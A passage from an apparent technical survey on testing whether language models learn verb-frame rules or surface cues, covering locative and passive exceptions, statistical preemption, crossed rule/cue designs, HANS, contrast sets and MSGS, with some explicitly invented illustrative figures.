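Hu and colleagues derive what the difference measures from their model of messages and errors. Let *s* be an acceptable sentence that expresses the message *m*, and let *s*′ be a version of it with one error. If errors are rare, with probability ε, then approximately

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

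The message appears in both expressions, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx -\log \varepsilon - \log A$$

The difference therefore reflects how unlikely the error is, regardless of how odd the event is. *A* accounts for other messages a speaker might have meant to express when producing *s*′. It grows when those messages are common, but the derivation treats it as constant across pairs.

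The researchers tested the first consequence on English and Chinese sentence pairs from five benchmarks. As the formulas predict, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning.

Locative pairs make the assumption about *A* less plausible. "\*Pour the glass with water" differs by one word from the common phrase "fill the glass with water", and a model may give the bad sentence some probability because of that resemblance. "\*Drip the floor with paint" has no equally common neighbour, so the difference for "drip" could be larger even if speakers find both sentences equally bad.

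Probabilities are also harder to interpret for verbs that allow both frames. Hu and colleagues treat the choice between two grammatical wordings as part of the message. On that view, a higher probability for "load hay into the wagon" than for "load the wagon with hay" reflects a preference between two acceptable sentences and is not evidence that the model treats either as ungrammatical.

The preference for "load" can serve as a reference point for the other verbs. Let *D* be the log-probability of a verb's into-frame sentence minus that of its with-frame sentence, and suppose a model gives these invented values:

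| Verb | *D* | *D* minus the value for "load" |
|---|---|---|
| pour | 12 | +7 |
| load | 5 | 0 |
| fill | 2 | −3 |

A standard minimal-pair test would mark this model wrong on "fill", because *D* is positive and so "\*fill water into the glass" has the higher probability. But the model is biased towards the into-frame with every verb, and less so with "fill" than with "load". This means it has learned something about "fill", but the general bias outweighs it. In practice, the reference point should be an average over several alternating verbs, with nouns of similar length and frequency.

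Even a corrected difference does not show its cause. The model may have learned Pinker's classes, or that "pour the" rarely comes before "glass". To find the cause, researchers have to change the text the model learns from.

### Learning from text which verbs resist the passive

Exceptions to the English passive pose the same puzzle as the locative. "The meeting lasted one hour" is fine, but "\*One hour was lasted by the meeting" is not. Speakers accept "the editor was defenestrated by the writer" even though they have probably never heard it, so never having heard the passive of "last" can't be their only reason for rejecting it.

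Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, first tested linguists' claims about which verbs resist the passive by asking people to rate sentences. They kept the ratings of 60 participants, who judged active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated both versions of the same sentence. The "passive drop", the average rating of the active sentences minus that of the passive ones, was 61.9 points for verbs of duration such as "last" and 8.9 for ordinary verbs such as "hit". It was 8.4 for "emit" and similar verbs, which linguists had listed as resisting the passive, so a yes/no label taken from the literature would have been wrong for that whole class.

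They then trained five copies of a small GPT-2 network from scratch on 100 million words of web text, about as many as an English speaker encounters by adolescence. The networks received no acceptability labels. Their passive drops, calculated from log-probabilities, correlated with people's at 0.91 across the 28 verbs. A trigram model trained on the same text reached 0.68, partly because the test sentences contained sequences that were informative on their own, such as "was lasted by". Only one test sentence appeared word for word in the training text.

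The networks did much worse on a larger set of 475 verbs collected by other researchers, where the correlation was 0.42. The human ratings in that set are noisier, with a reliability of 0.73 compared with 0.93 in the first, but the noise doesn't account for the whole gap. Leong and Linzen also point out that the ordinary verbs in their own set are all fairly common, so they probably appeared in the passive many times in the networks' training data. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence of how the networks would handle rare verbs like "defenestrate".

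In the same study, Leong and Linzen tested entrenchment by changing how often verbs occur in the active and the passive. In the original text, "drop" occurred in 3,279 active sentences with an object and 1,146 passive ones, while "last" occurred in 723 active and 4 passive. They deleted nearly all the passives of "drop" to match the ratio for "last", leaving 3,253 active sentences and 18 passive ones. They did the same for 12 pairs of verbs and trained five new networks on each altered text.

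The passive drop of the altered verb rose in all 12 cases, by 2 to 4 points on the log-probability scale, and other verbs showed no significant change. This is good evidence that the networks use the ratio. But the verb "drop" did not become as bad in the passive as "last". The two verbs in a pair converged in only one case, where the score of the comparison verb, "resemble", had also changed unexpectedly. The ratio must be one of several sources of information the networks use.

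A verb's meaning might also indicate whether it can be passive. Pinker proposed that a verb can be passive if its action affects its object, as dropping affects a cup but lasting does not affect an hour. To test this, Leong and Linzen put "last", "cost" and "resemble" in place of verbs such as "drop" in active sentences, producing text like "The pilot lasted it into the water". They removed an equal number of the three verbs' own active sentences to keep their frequencies steady. Replacing 30% of the verbs' own sentences reduced their passive drop by an average of 1.25 points, and replacing 70% reduced it by 2.53.

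The results for meaning are less secure than those for frequency. They were consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last", perhaps because most uses of "last" have no object and so the experiment left them unchanged. In another experiment with an invented verb, contexts with strongly affected objects made the passive slightly worse. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, although Leong and Linzen count this result as support.

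### Removing a construction altogether

Deleting most passives of a verb still leaves a few in the training text. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, instead removed whole constructions from Wikipedia text. They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the network design behind GPT-2 and most current models, on the filtered text. They wrote 15 filters, each aimed at one or more test sets in BLiMP, and compared the accuracy of models trained with and without each filter on the sets it targeted.

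Their passive filter addresses the problem of absent forms. BLiMP contrasts "Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina" with "\*Jeffrey's sons are smiled by Tina". The filter removed every sentence it detected that used one of the test's verbs in the passive, about 2.7% of all sentences. A network trained on the rest had encountered neither "are insulted by" nor "are smiled by", so it could prefer the first only by generalising from other verbs and from how "insult" and "smile" behave elsewhere.

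Patil and colleagues found that, across the filters as a whole, removing the construction had little effect on the networks' judgements. The transformers predicted text better than the LSTMs but generalised no better. The small effect of removal counts against the idea that a network can reject a form only because a particular string is missing from its training text. The passive contrast is easy to learn, though, because many active sentences show that "insult" takes an object and "smile" doesn't. "Pour" and "spray" are harder to tell apart because both take objects, and often the same ones.

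Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, asked a similar question about "give the boy the ball" and "give the ball to the boy". English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, and a small model trained on 88 million words learned the same preference. Its preference for the "give the boy the ball" order had a correlation of −0.43 with the relative length of the recipient, so the preference was stronger when the recipient was relatively short. The researchers then altered the datives in the training text and retrained the model.

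| Datives in the training text | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 |
| Every dative in both orders | −0.33 |
| Every dative in the opposite order | 0.03 |
| No datives | −0.24 |
| No verbs followed by two phrases | −0.22 |

More than half of the effect remained when the model had seen essentially no datives. A hand check of 4,000 supposedly dative-free sentences found one dative, which suggested that about 2,250 were left in the whole text. The team added the same number of reversed datives to cancel them out. In the last condition, they also removed constructions like the locative, because the model could have learned the pattern from them.

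The remaining effect seems to come from word order in general. Yao and colleagues rearranged all the other sentences to put short phrases first, long phrases first, or phrases in random order. The preference in datives was strongest in the short-first language and reversed in a language that put long phrases first and verbs last.

A model can acquire a preference about a construction from sentences that don't contain it. But the preference Yao and colleagues found concerns length, and their test used verbs that generally allow both orders. A model can't use a general preference for putting short phrases first to work out that "pour" and "fill" take different frames. That preference can still distort a locative test, because the long final phrase gives "load the wagon with hay from the upper field" an advantage whatever the verb. Their results are a good reason to match the lengths of the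 two noun phrases before running the test.

### Statistical preemption

Construction grammar, a school of linguistics that treats sentence patterns as learned pairings of form and meaning, proposes statistical preemption as an answer to Baker's paradox. This is a process in which a learner comes to reject a form after repeatedly hearing a competing form where the first would have served. For example, someone who keeps hearing "she donated the books to the library" concludes that "\*she donated the library the books", which would have meant the same thing, is not an option.

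In the definition Guo and colleagues use for comparison, entrenchment depends on how often the learner hears the verb in any construction. "It poured all night" would add to the entrenchment of "pour", but it wouldn't preempt the with-frame ("pour the glass with water"), because a speaker describing the weather wouldn't have used that frame.

Guo and colleagues estimate preemption as the share of a verb's relevant uses that are in its more common frame, and entrenchment as the logarithm of the verb's total frequency. Across the verbs in their study, preemption predicted the models' surprisal differences with a partial correlation of 0.72 after controlling for entrenchment, compared with 0.24 for entrenchment after controlling for preemption. When the same measures were used to predict people's choices between dative sentences, the figures were 0.58 for preemption and 0.12 for entrenchment.

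Leong and Linzen call their active-to-passive ratio a measure of entrenchment, but it carries almost the same information as Guo and colleagues' preemption score. Applying that score to the passive counts gives 0.99 for "last" and 0.74 for "drop". The two studies therefore agree more than their terms suggest. In both, the important quantity is how often a verb occurs in one form relative to the other.

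A share of uses is still only a stand-in for competition between forms with the same purpose. Guo and colleagues compared verbs that have one dominant competing frame against equally frequent verbs that don't. In LLaMA-2 7B, the surprisal difference averaged 2.36 bits per word for the first group and 0.91 for the second. Total frequency can't explain this gap, since the groups were matched on it. But they defined the first group as verbs with at least 60% of their uses in one frame, and most of the second as verbs with no more than 45% in any frame, so a model that copied the proportions in its training text would show a similar gap.

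Their causal experiment used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and ten dative verbs that moderately favoured one frame. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 unlabelled sentences per condition, with five random seeds, and measured how far the surprisal difference moved from its starting value of about 0.9 bits.

| Change in the fine-tuning text | Shift in bits per word |
|---|---|
| Usual frame three times as frequent | +0.73 |
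| Both frames equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Less usual frame three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Ten control verbs, balanced text | +0.03 |

Guo and colleagues stress that +0.73 is a larger change than −0.29. They argue that a model that only followed frequency would have moved equally far in both directions, whereas preemption gives extra weight to the established form. They also concede a simpler explanation, that pretraining had already favoured the usual frame, so the first condition reinforced that preference while the third worked against it.

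The gap between −0.43 and −0.29 is harder to explain on either reading. Elsewhere in the study, a weakly preempted verb has 55% to 79% of its uses in one frame. If the ten verbs came from that range, tripling the other frame would make it between 0.8 and 2.5 times as frequent as the usual one. For most of the verbs, that would be a bigger change than making the frames equal, yet it had a smaller effect. The experiment shows that a small model's preferences respond to the balance of frames for particular verbs, but it is weaker evidence for the inhibitory mechanism that preemption theory proposes.

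### How far text alone can go

These experiments make it hard to argue that exceptions to a verb pattern can't be learned from text without negative feedback. Networks that had seen only ordinary sentences reproduced people's ratings of passives quite accurately, and their judgements changed when the researchers changed the sentences. The evidence against the claim that locative contrasts in particular can't be learned this way is weaker, because none of these studies compared a model's locative preferences with people's, verb by verb.

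The evidence that the model's preferences differ from people's is strongest for rare verbs. People had no real preference between the two dative frames for "cable", as in cabling someone money, and chose one of them 51% of the time. LLaMA-2 7B showed a surprisal difference of 1.82 bits per word between the frames, larger than for "ship" or "lend". Guo and colleagues attribute this to the old-fashioned texts in which "cable" occurs. People seem to generalise from similar verbs here, while the model's preferences follow recorded usage more closely. If the model treats "ladle" the same way, it could reject "\*ladle the floor with paint" because it has rarely or never seen that pattern, which would also lead it to reject acceptable sentences with other rare verbs.

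Success would not settle how children learn, either. By the age when they stop making such errors, children have heard far fewer words than the networks were trained on, but they can also see the events that sentences describe, such as pouring. Leong and Linzen therefore present their networks as proof that a learner could reach human-like judgements by tracking usage, and leave open whether people do.

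### Fine-tuning as a measuring instrument

Fine-tuning can also measure what a model already knew, if the training data don't contain the answer. In *An LSTM Adaptation Study of (Un)grammaticality*, Chowdhury and Zamparelli (2019) continued training language models on either grammatical or ungrammatical sentences, then tested them on other sentences. Models trained on grammatical sentences scored better, possibly because those sentences fitted more easily with what the models had already learned. The measure is then how easily the model learns, which requires no labels or questions about grammar.

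*Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (Davis and van Schijndel, 2021) examines how a verb affects which person a later pronoun refers to. People usually take "she" to be Sally in "Sally frightened Mary because she" and Mary in "Sally feared Mary because she". Models of some languages showed this pattern much more clearly than models of others. Davis and van Schijndel suspected that a competing tendency was masking it in Spanish and Italian, where speakers often leave out the subject pronoun. Fine-tuning that weakened this tendency revealed the pattern without teaching it.

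An evaluator could apply the same method to the invented model that preferred the into-frame with every verb, briefly fine-tuning it on unlabeled with-frame sentences that contain only alternating verbs, such as "load the wagon with hay" and "spray the wall with paint". If this lowered *D* by 5 for every verb, "fill" would move from 2 to −3 and "pour" from 12 to 7. The model would then pass the minimal-pair test on both verbs, and it could not have learned the difference between them from the fine-tuning sentences, which contain neither verb.

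The sentences would also have to be neutral about the surface cues. If nearly all of them had a solid after "with", the model could learn to expect solids there, and the evaluator would have created the liquid shortcut while measuring what the model knew before fine-tuning.

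## Test sentences in which the rule and the cue disagree

Many evaluators have only the finished model, with no earlier copy to measure, no knowledge of its training data, and no way to retrain it. Once a cue-only baseline has shown that a cue predicts the labels, they can still write test sentences on which the cue and the target rule give different verdicts, and see which one the model follows.

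### Crossing the rule with the cue

The full design has four kinds of sentence. The rule is either satisfied or broken, and a cue that favours acceptance is either present or absent. For each kind, the evaluator records the share of sentences the model accepts. These figures are invented:

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule satisfied | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Rule broken | 0.70 | 0.10 |

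On the matching items, the model correctly accepts 95% of the sentences that follow the rule and contain the cue, and correctly rejects 90% of those that do neither. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the two) is 0.925. On the conflict items, it accepts only 40% of the sentences that follow the rule but lack the cue, and rejects only 30% of those that break the rule but contain the cue, so its balanced accuracy is 0.35.

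The same four numbers give the average effect of the rule, *R*, and of the cue, *C*:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.95 - 0.70) + (0.40 - 0.10)\right] = 0.275$$

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.95 - 0.40) + (0.70 - 0.10)\right] = 0.575$$

This model has learned something about the rule, but the cue affects its verdicts about twice as much. The two accuracies follow directly from the effects:

$$\text{matching} = \frac{1 + R + C}{2}, \qquad \text{conflict} = \frac{1 + R - C}{2}$$

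Accuracy on matching items depends only on the sum of the rule's effect, *R*, and the cue's effect, *C*, so adding more matching items cannot show which is larger. Accuracy on conflict items drops below 0.5 exactly when *C* is larger than *R*. On an ordinary test set with 2% conflict items, this model would score about 0.91.

The test needs both acceptable and unacceptable conflict items. A model that accepts everything, as BERT nearly did with the locatives, would look immune to the cue if the test included only acceptable conflict items, because it gets all of those right. If the two kinds are weighted equally, the model scores 0.5 and both effects are zero.

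Whether the rule has a larger or smaller effect when the cue is present depends on the scale. In acceptance rates, the effect is smaller with the cue (0.25) than without it (0.30), but rates near 1 have little room to rise. In log-odds, the effect is larger with the cue (2.10) than without it (1.79).

### Liquids and solids in the locative

For the liquid shortcut, the cue that favours acceptance is a solid after "with". Two verbs and two nouns are enough for one complete set:

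| | Solid | Liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Verb allows the with-frame | fill the bucket with gravel | fill the bucket with water |
| Verb forbids the with-frame | \*pour the bucket with gravel | \*pour the bucket with water |

The conflict items are "fill the bucket with water" and "\*pour the bucket with gravel". They differ only in the verb and the last noun. Further sets should use other nouns, because "water" and "gravel" also differ in frequency.

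Finding more verbs is difficult. "Dump" and "spill" work because people dump and spill both liquids and solids. "Drip" and "dribble" need a liquid, so a model might reject "\*drip the floor with gravel" only because it describes something impossible. "Glue" and "pin" need a solid. Many verbs that allow the with-frame are just as limited. People soak things with liquids and decorate them with solids, though "cover" and "sprinkle" work with both.

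An evaluator could fill the gaps with different verbs for each noun type, such as "glue" for solids and "drip" for liquids. Veres and Sampson's test with solids did something like this. A difference between the "glue" and "drip" sentences could then come from either the verb or the noun. Gravel, sand and rice are also awkward examples of solids because they flow, so a model may represent them much as it represents liquids.

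When only a few verbs are suitable, writing twenty sentences for each adds less precision than the number of sentences suggests. An accuracy of 0.35 on 100 independent conflict sentences has a standard error of about 0.05. If the 100 sentences come from five verbs and the model treats all sentences with the same verb alike, the standard error is about 0.21.

Some verbs also have disputed labels. "Drizzle" is among the 30 alternating verbs that *Blackbird Language Matrices* takes from VerbNet, an online dictionary of verb classes, but Pinker's narrow classes put it with "drip", which does not alternate. "Drizzle the salad with oil" would therefore be a conflict item on one list and a matching item on the other, so it should stay out of the test until people have rated it.

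### HANS

The best-known test of this kind uses the same task as SNLI, natural language inference: does one sentence (the premise) entail another (the hypothesis)? McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, a set of 392,702 labelled pairs, had learned three shortcuts, which they call heuristics:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
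- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept".

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. The MNLI training set favors all three. It has 2,158 pairs that support lexical overlap and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the heuristic.

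Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs. For each heuristic, five templates produce matching items, on which the heuristic gives the right answer, and five produce conflict items, on which it gives the wrong one. Each template produces 1,000 pairs. All four models they tested scored between 93% and 100% on the matching items for each heuristic. The table gives the models' accuracy on MNLI and on the conflict items, where guessing would score 50%.

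| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT got 16% of the lexical overlap pairs right, but its accuracy varied widely by sentence type. It got 39% of the pairs with conjunctions right, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that only swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues think BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, because it did well on subject-verb agreement in other work. They think the examples in MNLI didn't make it clear that the difference mattered for inference.

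HANS covers only half of the crossed design, because every hypothesis consists of words from its premise and so the cue is always present. A model that answered "entailment" to every pair would show the same pattern as one that relied on the overlap. The MNLI scores rule out a constant answer on ordinary text, but a model could still give one on short template sentences about judges and actors. Testing pairs in the same style without the overlap, such as "The judge slept" with "The lawyer danced", would distinguish these two explanations.

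These models are long out of date, and their scores are no guide to current ones. The design has lasted better.

### A hundred copies of one model

BERT's 16% came from one fine-tuned copy. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

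On MNLI's development set, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On the conflict items for lexical overlap, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On items with swapped subjects and objects, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Accuracy varied less on the conflict items for the subsequence heuristic (1% to 14%) and the constituent heuristic (3% to 24%).

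Two researchers could follow the same training recipe, train one model each, and reach opposite conclusions about whether MNLI teaches a model to ignore word order. If two recipes were equally good and varied this much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of 17 points. Averaging ten runs of each would reduce that to about 5. Any claim about a training method or an architecture therefore needs runs with several seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices).

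An evaluator who only needs to know how one finished model behaves can test that copy on the conflict items and doesn't need other seeds. But the result doesn't carry over to another copy, even one with an identical score on the standard test. This variation between copies also weakens any explanation of why ELECTRA-large did so well on the locatives. Veres and Sampson tested one fine-tuned copy, so its high score could be due to its pretraining or to the luck of the run.

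McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end at many points that fit MNLI equally well, and that small accidents determine which one a run reaches. Later work partly supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and co-authors found that dividing the 100 copies by their lexical-overlap scores gives almost the same two groups as dividing them by basin. A basin is a region of low-loss parameter settings, separated from other basins by settings with higher loss. If this finding is right, a copy that has settled on the overlap heuristic probably won't abandon it after a little more training on the same data.

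### Contrast sets

A crossed design only tests cues that somebody has thought of. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose a method that doesn't require identifying a cue first. An expert slightly edits an existing test item so that its correct label changes. The edits leave most of the item's other features intact, including those nobody has noticed, so a model that relied on them will tend to repeat its old answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right.

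A locative contrast set could start from "Bobby filled the glass with water". Changing the verb gives "\*Bobby poured the glass with water", changing the frame gives "\*Bobby filled water into the glass", and changing both gives "Bobby poured water into the glass". A model that rejects liquids after "with" and accepts everything else gets two of the four right, for an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of 0%. So does a model that always prefers the into-frame, and so does one that rejects every sentence with "fill". To get all four right, a model has to use the verb and the frame together, although it could do this by memorizing which frame each of the two verbs takes.

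Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored lower on all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. In the example closest to verb frames, a parser had to decide which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase goes with "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it goes with "demanded". The parser attached 64.7% of the original phrases and 46.0% of the edited ones correctly, but got both right in only 17.3% of the pairs. If all three figures cover the same 150 pairs, it got exactly one of the two right in about three-quarters of them. A parser that relied mostly on the words before the phrase, and little on the phrase itself, would be expected to produce this pattern.

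Most edits took the experts between one and three minutes, so a set of 1,000 would take 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise writing the edits without looking at a model's answers, because they would otherwise reflect that model's weaknesses. They also warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that failing one shows that a model lacks the intended rule, but passing doesn't prove that the model has it, since nobody can write every relevant edit.

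### Wrong answers with a known fault

Every wrong answer in the *Blackbird Language Matrices* puzzles breaks a known rule, so a model's choice shows what kind of mistake it made, which a yes/no test can't do. Each spray/load puzzle, a type that first appeared in *BLM-s/lE* (2023), has seven sentences in a fixed pattern, such as "I pumped the pipes with regular air" and "The suitcase was loaded by the buyer", and nine candidates for the eighth. One wrong candidate, "The stuff sticks Bob in the truck", swaps the person with the thing moved. Another, "I brushed mascara under the surface", has the wrong preposition.

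The researchers used a version of ELECTRA or an early GPT model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then trained a small network on 2,000 puzzles. In the hardest condition, each training puzzle used the same words throughout, but the test puzzles varied nearly all of them. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still above 0.40 in this condition, while guessing would find the right answer one time in nine.

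In the hardest condition, the network's errors were mostly sentences with a missing, extra or wrong preposition. In the other conditions, swapped roles were more prominent. *Blackbird Language Matrices* treats the preposition errors as grammatical sentences that don't fit the sequence, and concludes that the network learned the grammar but not the logic of the puzzle. "I brushed mascara under the surface" fits that description, but "Farmers have to squirt a tiny bit of oil everything", which illustrates the missing preposition, isn't grammatical. The conclusion may still be right for some of the errors, but the preposition errors can't support it without ratings of whether the sentences are grammatical.

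The multiple-choice format would work as a test for shortcuts if each wrong answer matched a different cue. For example, the correct choice could be "fill the big bucket with water", and the alternatives "\*pour the big bucket with gravel" and "\*pour the bucket with water". A model that avoids liquids after "with" would choose the first alternative, and one that prefers short sentences would choose the second.

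### Are conflict items just odd sentences?

If a cue predicts the labels well in ordinary text, exceptions to it are rare, so conflict items tend to be unusual sentences. A model might fail on "\*pour the bucket with gravel" because the wording or the event is unusual, even if it doesn't use the liquid cue. Failure on a single item is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the cue, but several controls can address this problem across a whole test.

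The direction of the errors is the most useful evidence. A model that guesses on conflict items will score around 0.5. A model that rejects anything odd will get the unacceptable conflict items right and the acceptable ones wrong, so it will also score around 0.5. To score 0.35, as in the invented example, a model has to accept unacceptable sentences with the cue more often than acceptable sentences without it. Oddness could explain that only if the acceptable sentences were odder than the unacceptable ones.

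The evaluator can check this by putting the same words in the permitted frame. If the model accepts "pour gravel into the bucket", neither the event nor the vocabulary is the problem. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that were plausible as the subject or object of their verbs. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each frame the sentence pair required, so that a model wouldn't fail because it had never seen "believe" followed by a clause.

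People should take the test as well. The 95 crowd workers who passed the control questions averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. Crowd workers in an earlier study had scored 92% on MNLI, which suggests that HANS is harder for people too. But difficulty alone can't account for BERT's lopsided errors, because the crowd workers who took HANS scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, whereas BERT did almost perfectly on the entailed pairs and very badly on the rest.

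The same check gives a less clear result for one of Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, Quoref, a reading test about what words like "he" refer to. On the edited items, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder or noisier items could account for nearly half of the model's drop. On the edited IMDb film reviews, the researchers' own scores fell by only 0.4 points, while the model's fell by 9.6.

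Ratings are more useful if people judge grammar and meaning separately. The Blackbird team did this for sentences with "roll" and similar verbs, using scales from 1 to 5. Both raters gave "The numbers rolled into a pillow" a 5 for grammar and a 1 for meaning. A single question about acceptability would have mixed the two. For the locatives, the evaluator can drop sentences that score low on meaning, or match the four cells of the crossed design on those scores.

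### Training on the conflict items

When a model fails on a contrast set, the obvious remedy is to train it on part of that set. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, did this with ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model trained on SNLI. The model scored 89.8% on SNLI's test set and 74.9% on a contrast set of 14,363 items that a program generated from SNLI. After further training on 20% of those items, it scored 90.7% on the other 80%, and its SNLI score hardly changed (89.3%). Most of the gain came from the first 1,500 items.

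The scores can't establish Petrov's conclusion that the model had moved from superficial patterns towards a better understanding of language. Before the extra training, the contrast set was an out-of-distribution test. During that training, the model saw thousands of items from the same generator, so the remaining 80% of the set became an in-distribution test. Programs that edit sentences leave regularities of their own, such as a typical place for a negation, and the model may have learned those.

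The error analysis is too small to show whether the extra training reduced the share of errors due to word overlap. Petrov sorted 20 wrong answers from before the training and 20 from after it, and attributed seven of the first group (35%) and two of the second (10%) to word overlap. If the true share had not changed, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in eight.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI and retrained BERT, which then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. They then repeated the training with some templates left out. Some of what BERT learned carried over to a template it hadn't trained on. It got every pair with a swapped subject and object right, whereas before the extra training it had got none right. But it also learned a new shortcut. Before the extra training, BERT correctly accepted every pair like "The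 authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors". When the added pairs included passives only where the hypothesis didn't follow, BERT got every pair of this kind wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

An evaluator needs new conflict items from another source to find out whether extra training has taught the rule. McCoy and colleagues tested their retrained BERT on another team's sentences about comparisons, a construction that doesn't occur in HANS. Its accuracy on the conflict items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suspect the gain was smaller for long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

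## Training on examples that fit both the rule and the cue

An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can find out which generalisation it learns when the labels fit both the rule and the cue, by training it only on matching items and then testing it on conflict items. For the liquid cue, the training set would contain labelled sentences like "load the wagon with hay" and "\*pour the glass with water". The evaluator would then check how the model labels "fill the bucket with water" and "\*pour the bucket with gravel".

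### The MSGS tasks

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), a dataset for 20 experiments of this kind. Each experiment pairs one of four linguistic features, which serve as the rule, with one of five surface features.

| Feature | Kind | Question about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic position | Linguistic | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? |
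| Syntactic construction | Linguistic | Is it built like "Sue is eager to sleep" and not like "Sue is likely to sleep"? |
| Syntactic category | Linguistic | Does it contain an adjective? |
| Morphology | Linguistic | Does it contain an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept"? |
| Lexical content | Surface | Does it contain "the"? |
| Absolute position | Surface | Is "the" the first word? |
| Relative position | Surface | Does "the" come before "a"? |
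| Length | Surface | Is it longer than a set number of words? |
| Orthography | Surface | Is it in title case? |

In MSGS, the classifier sorts sentences into two groups, and the labels don't depend on acceptability. The sentences are meant to be grammatical, though they are often odd. MSGS therefore measures which kind of feature a classifier tends to use. Most of the linguistic features in MSGS are simpler than the rule about locative verbs.

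In the task that pairs the main verb's form with the word "the", one training sentence with label 1 is "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase". Its main verb ends in "-ing" and it contains "the". Its partner with label 0, "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase", has neither property. The test sentences have one property without the other. In "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children", the main verb ends in "-ing" but there is no "the", so a classifier that follows the rule outputs 1 and one that follows the cue outputs 0.

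The training and test sentences come from different templates, and where a feature depends on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the two sets use different words. A classifier could fail on the conflict items simply because the templates are new. To check for this, Warstadt and colleagues also wrote matching items from the test templates. If a classifier does badly on those too, its results don't show a preference for either the rule or the cue.

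Nine control tasks, one per feature, test whether a network can learn each feature at all. In each task, the labels follow one feature and nothing else in the sentence predicts them. If a network can't learn to recognise the main verb, its choice of "the" doesn't show a preference. Warstadt and colleagues therefore dropped a network's results for a feature if its MCC on that feature's control was below 0.7.

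### The linguistic bias score

The score for each run is the Matthews correlation between the classifier's answers and the linguistic labels, calculated on conflict items only. Half of these items have label 1. If the classifier answers 1 on a share *a* of them and on a share *b* of the items with label 0, the formula for MCC simplifies to

$$\text{LBS} = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{(a+b)(2-a-b)}}$$

A classifier that always follows the linguistic feature has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its linguistic bias score (LBS) is 1. One that always follows the surface feature scores −1. The invented model in the crossed design accepted 40% of the acceptable conflict items and 70% of the unacceptable ones, so its LBS would be −0.30/0.995, or about −0.30. The rule's effect minus the cue's effect is also −0.30 (0.275 − 0.575). The two measures agree closely as long as the classifier gives both answers about equally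 often.

When the average over many runs is near 0, the individual scores need to be checked too, because ten runs at 1 and ten at −1 have the same average as twenty runs in which the model uses neither feature.

Real training data usually include a few conflict items, so Warstadt and colleagues repeated every task with inoculation, replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences (10, 30 or 100 sentences) with conflict items labelled by the linguistic feature. Two networks that both rely on the cue without inoculation can still differ in how many conflict items they need before they switch to the linguistic feature.

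### Recognising a feature long before preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining by training 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three on each of four amounts of text ranging from 1 million to 1 billion words. They also included the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned all 13 models on nine control tasks and on 20 ambiguous tasks at four levels of inoculation each, using three learning rates, for a total of 3,471 runs.

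| Words of pretraining | Share of conflict items at which the linguistic feature began to win |
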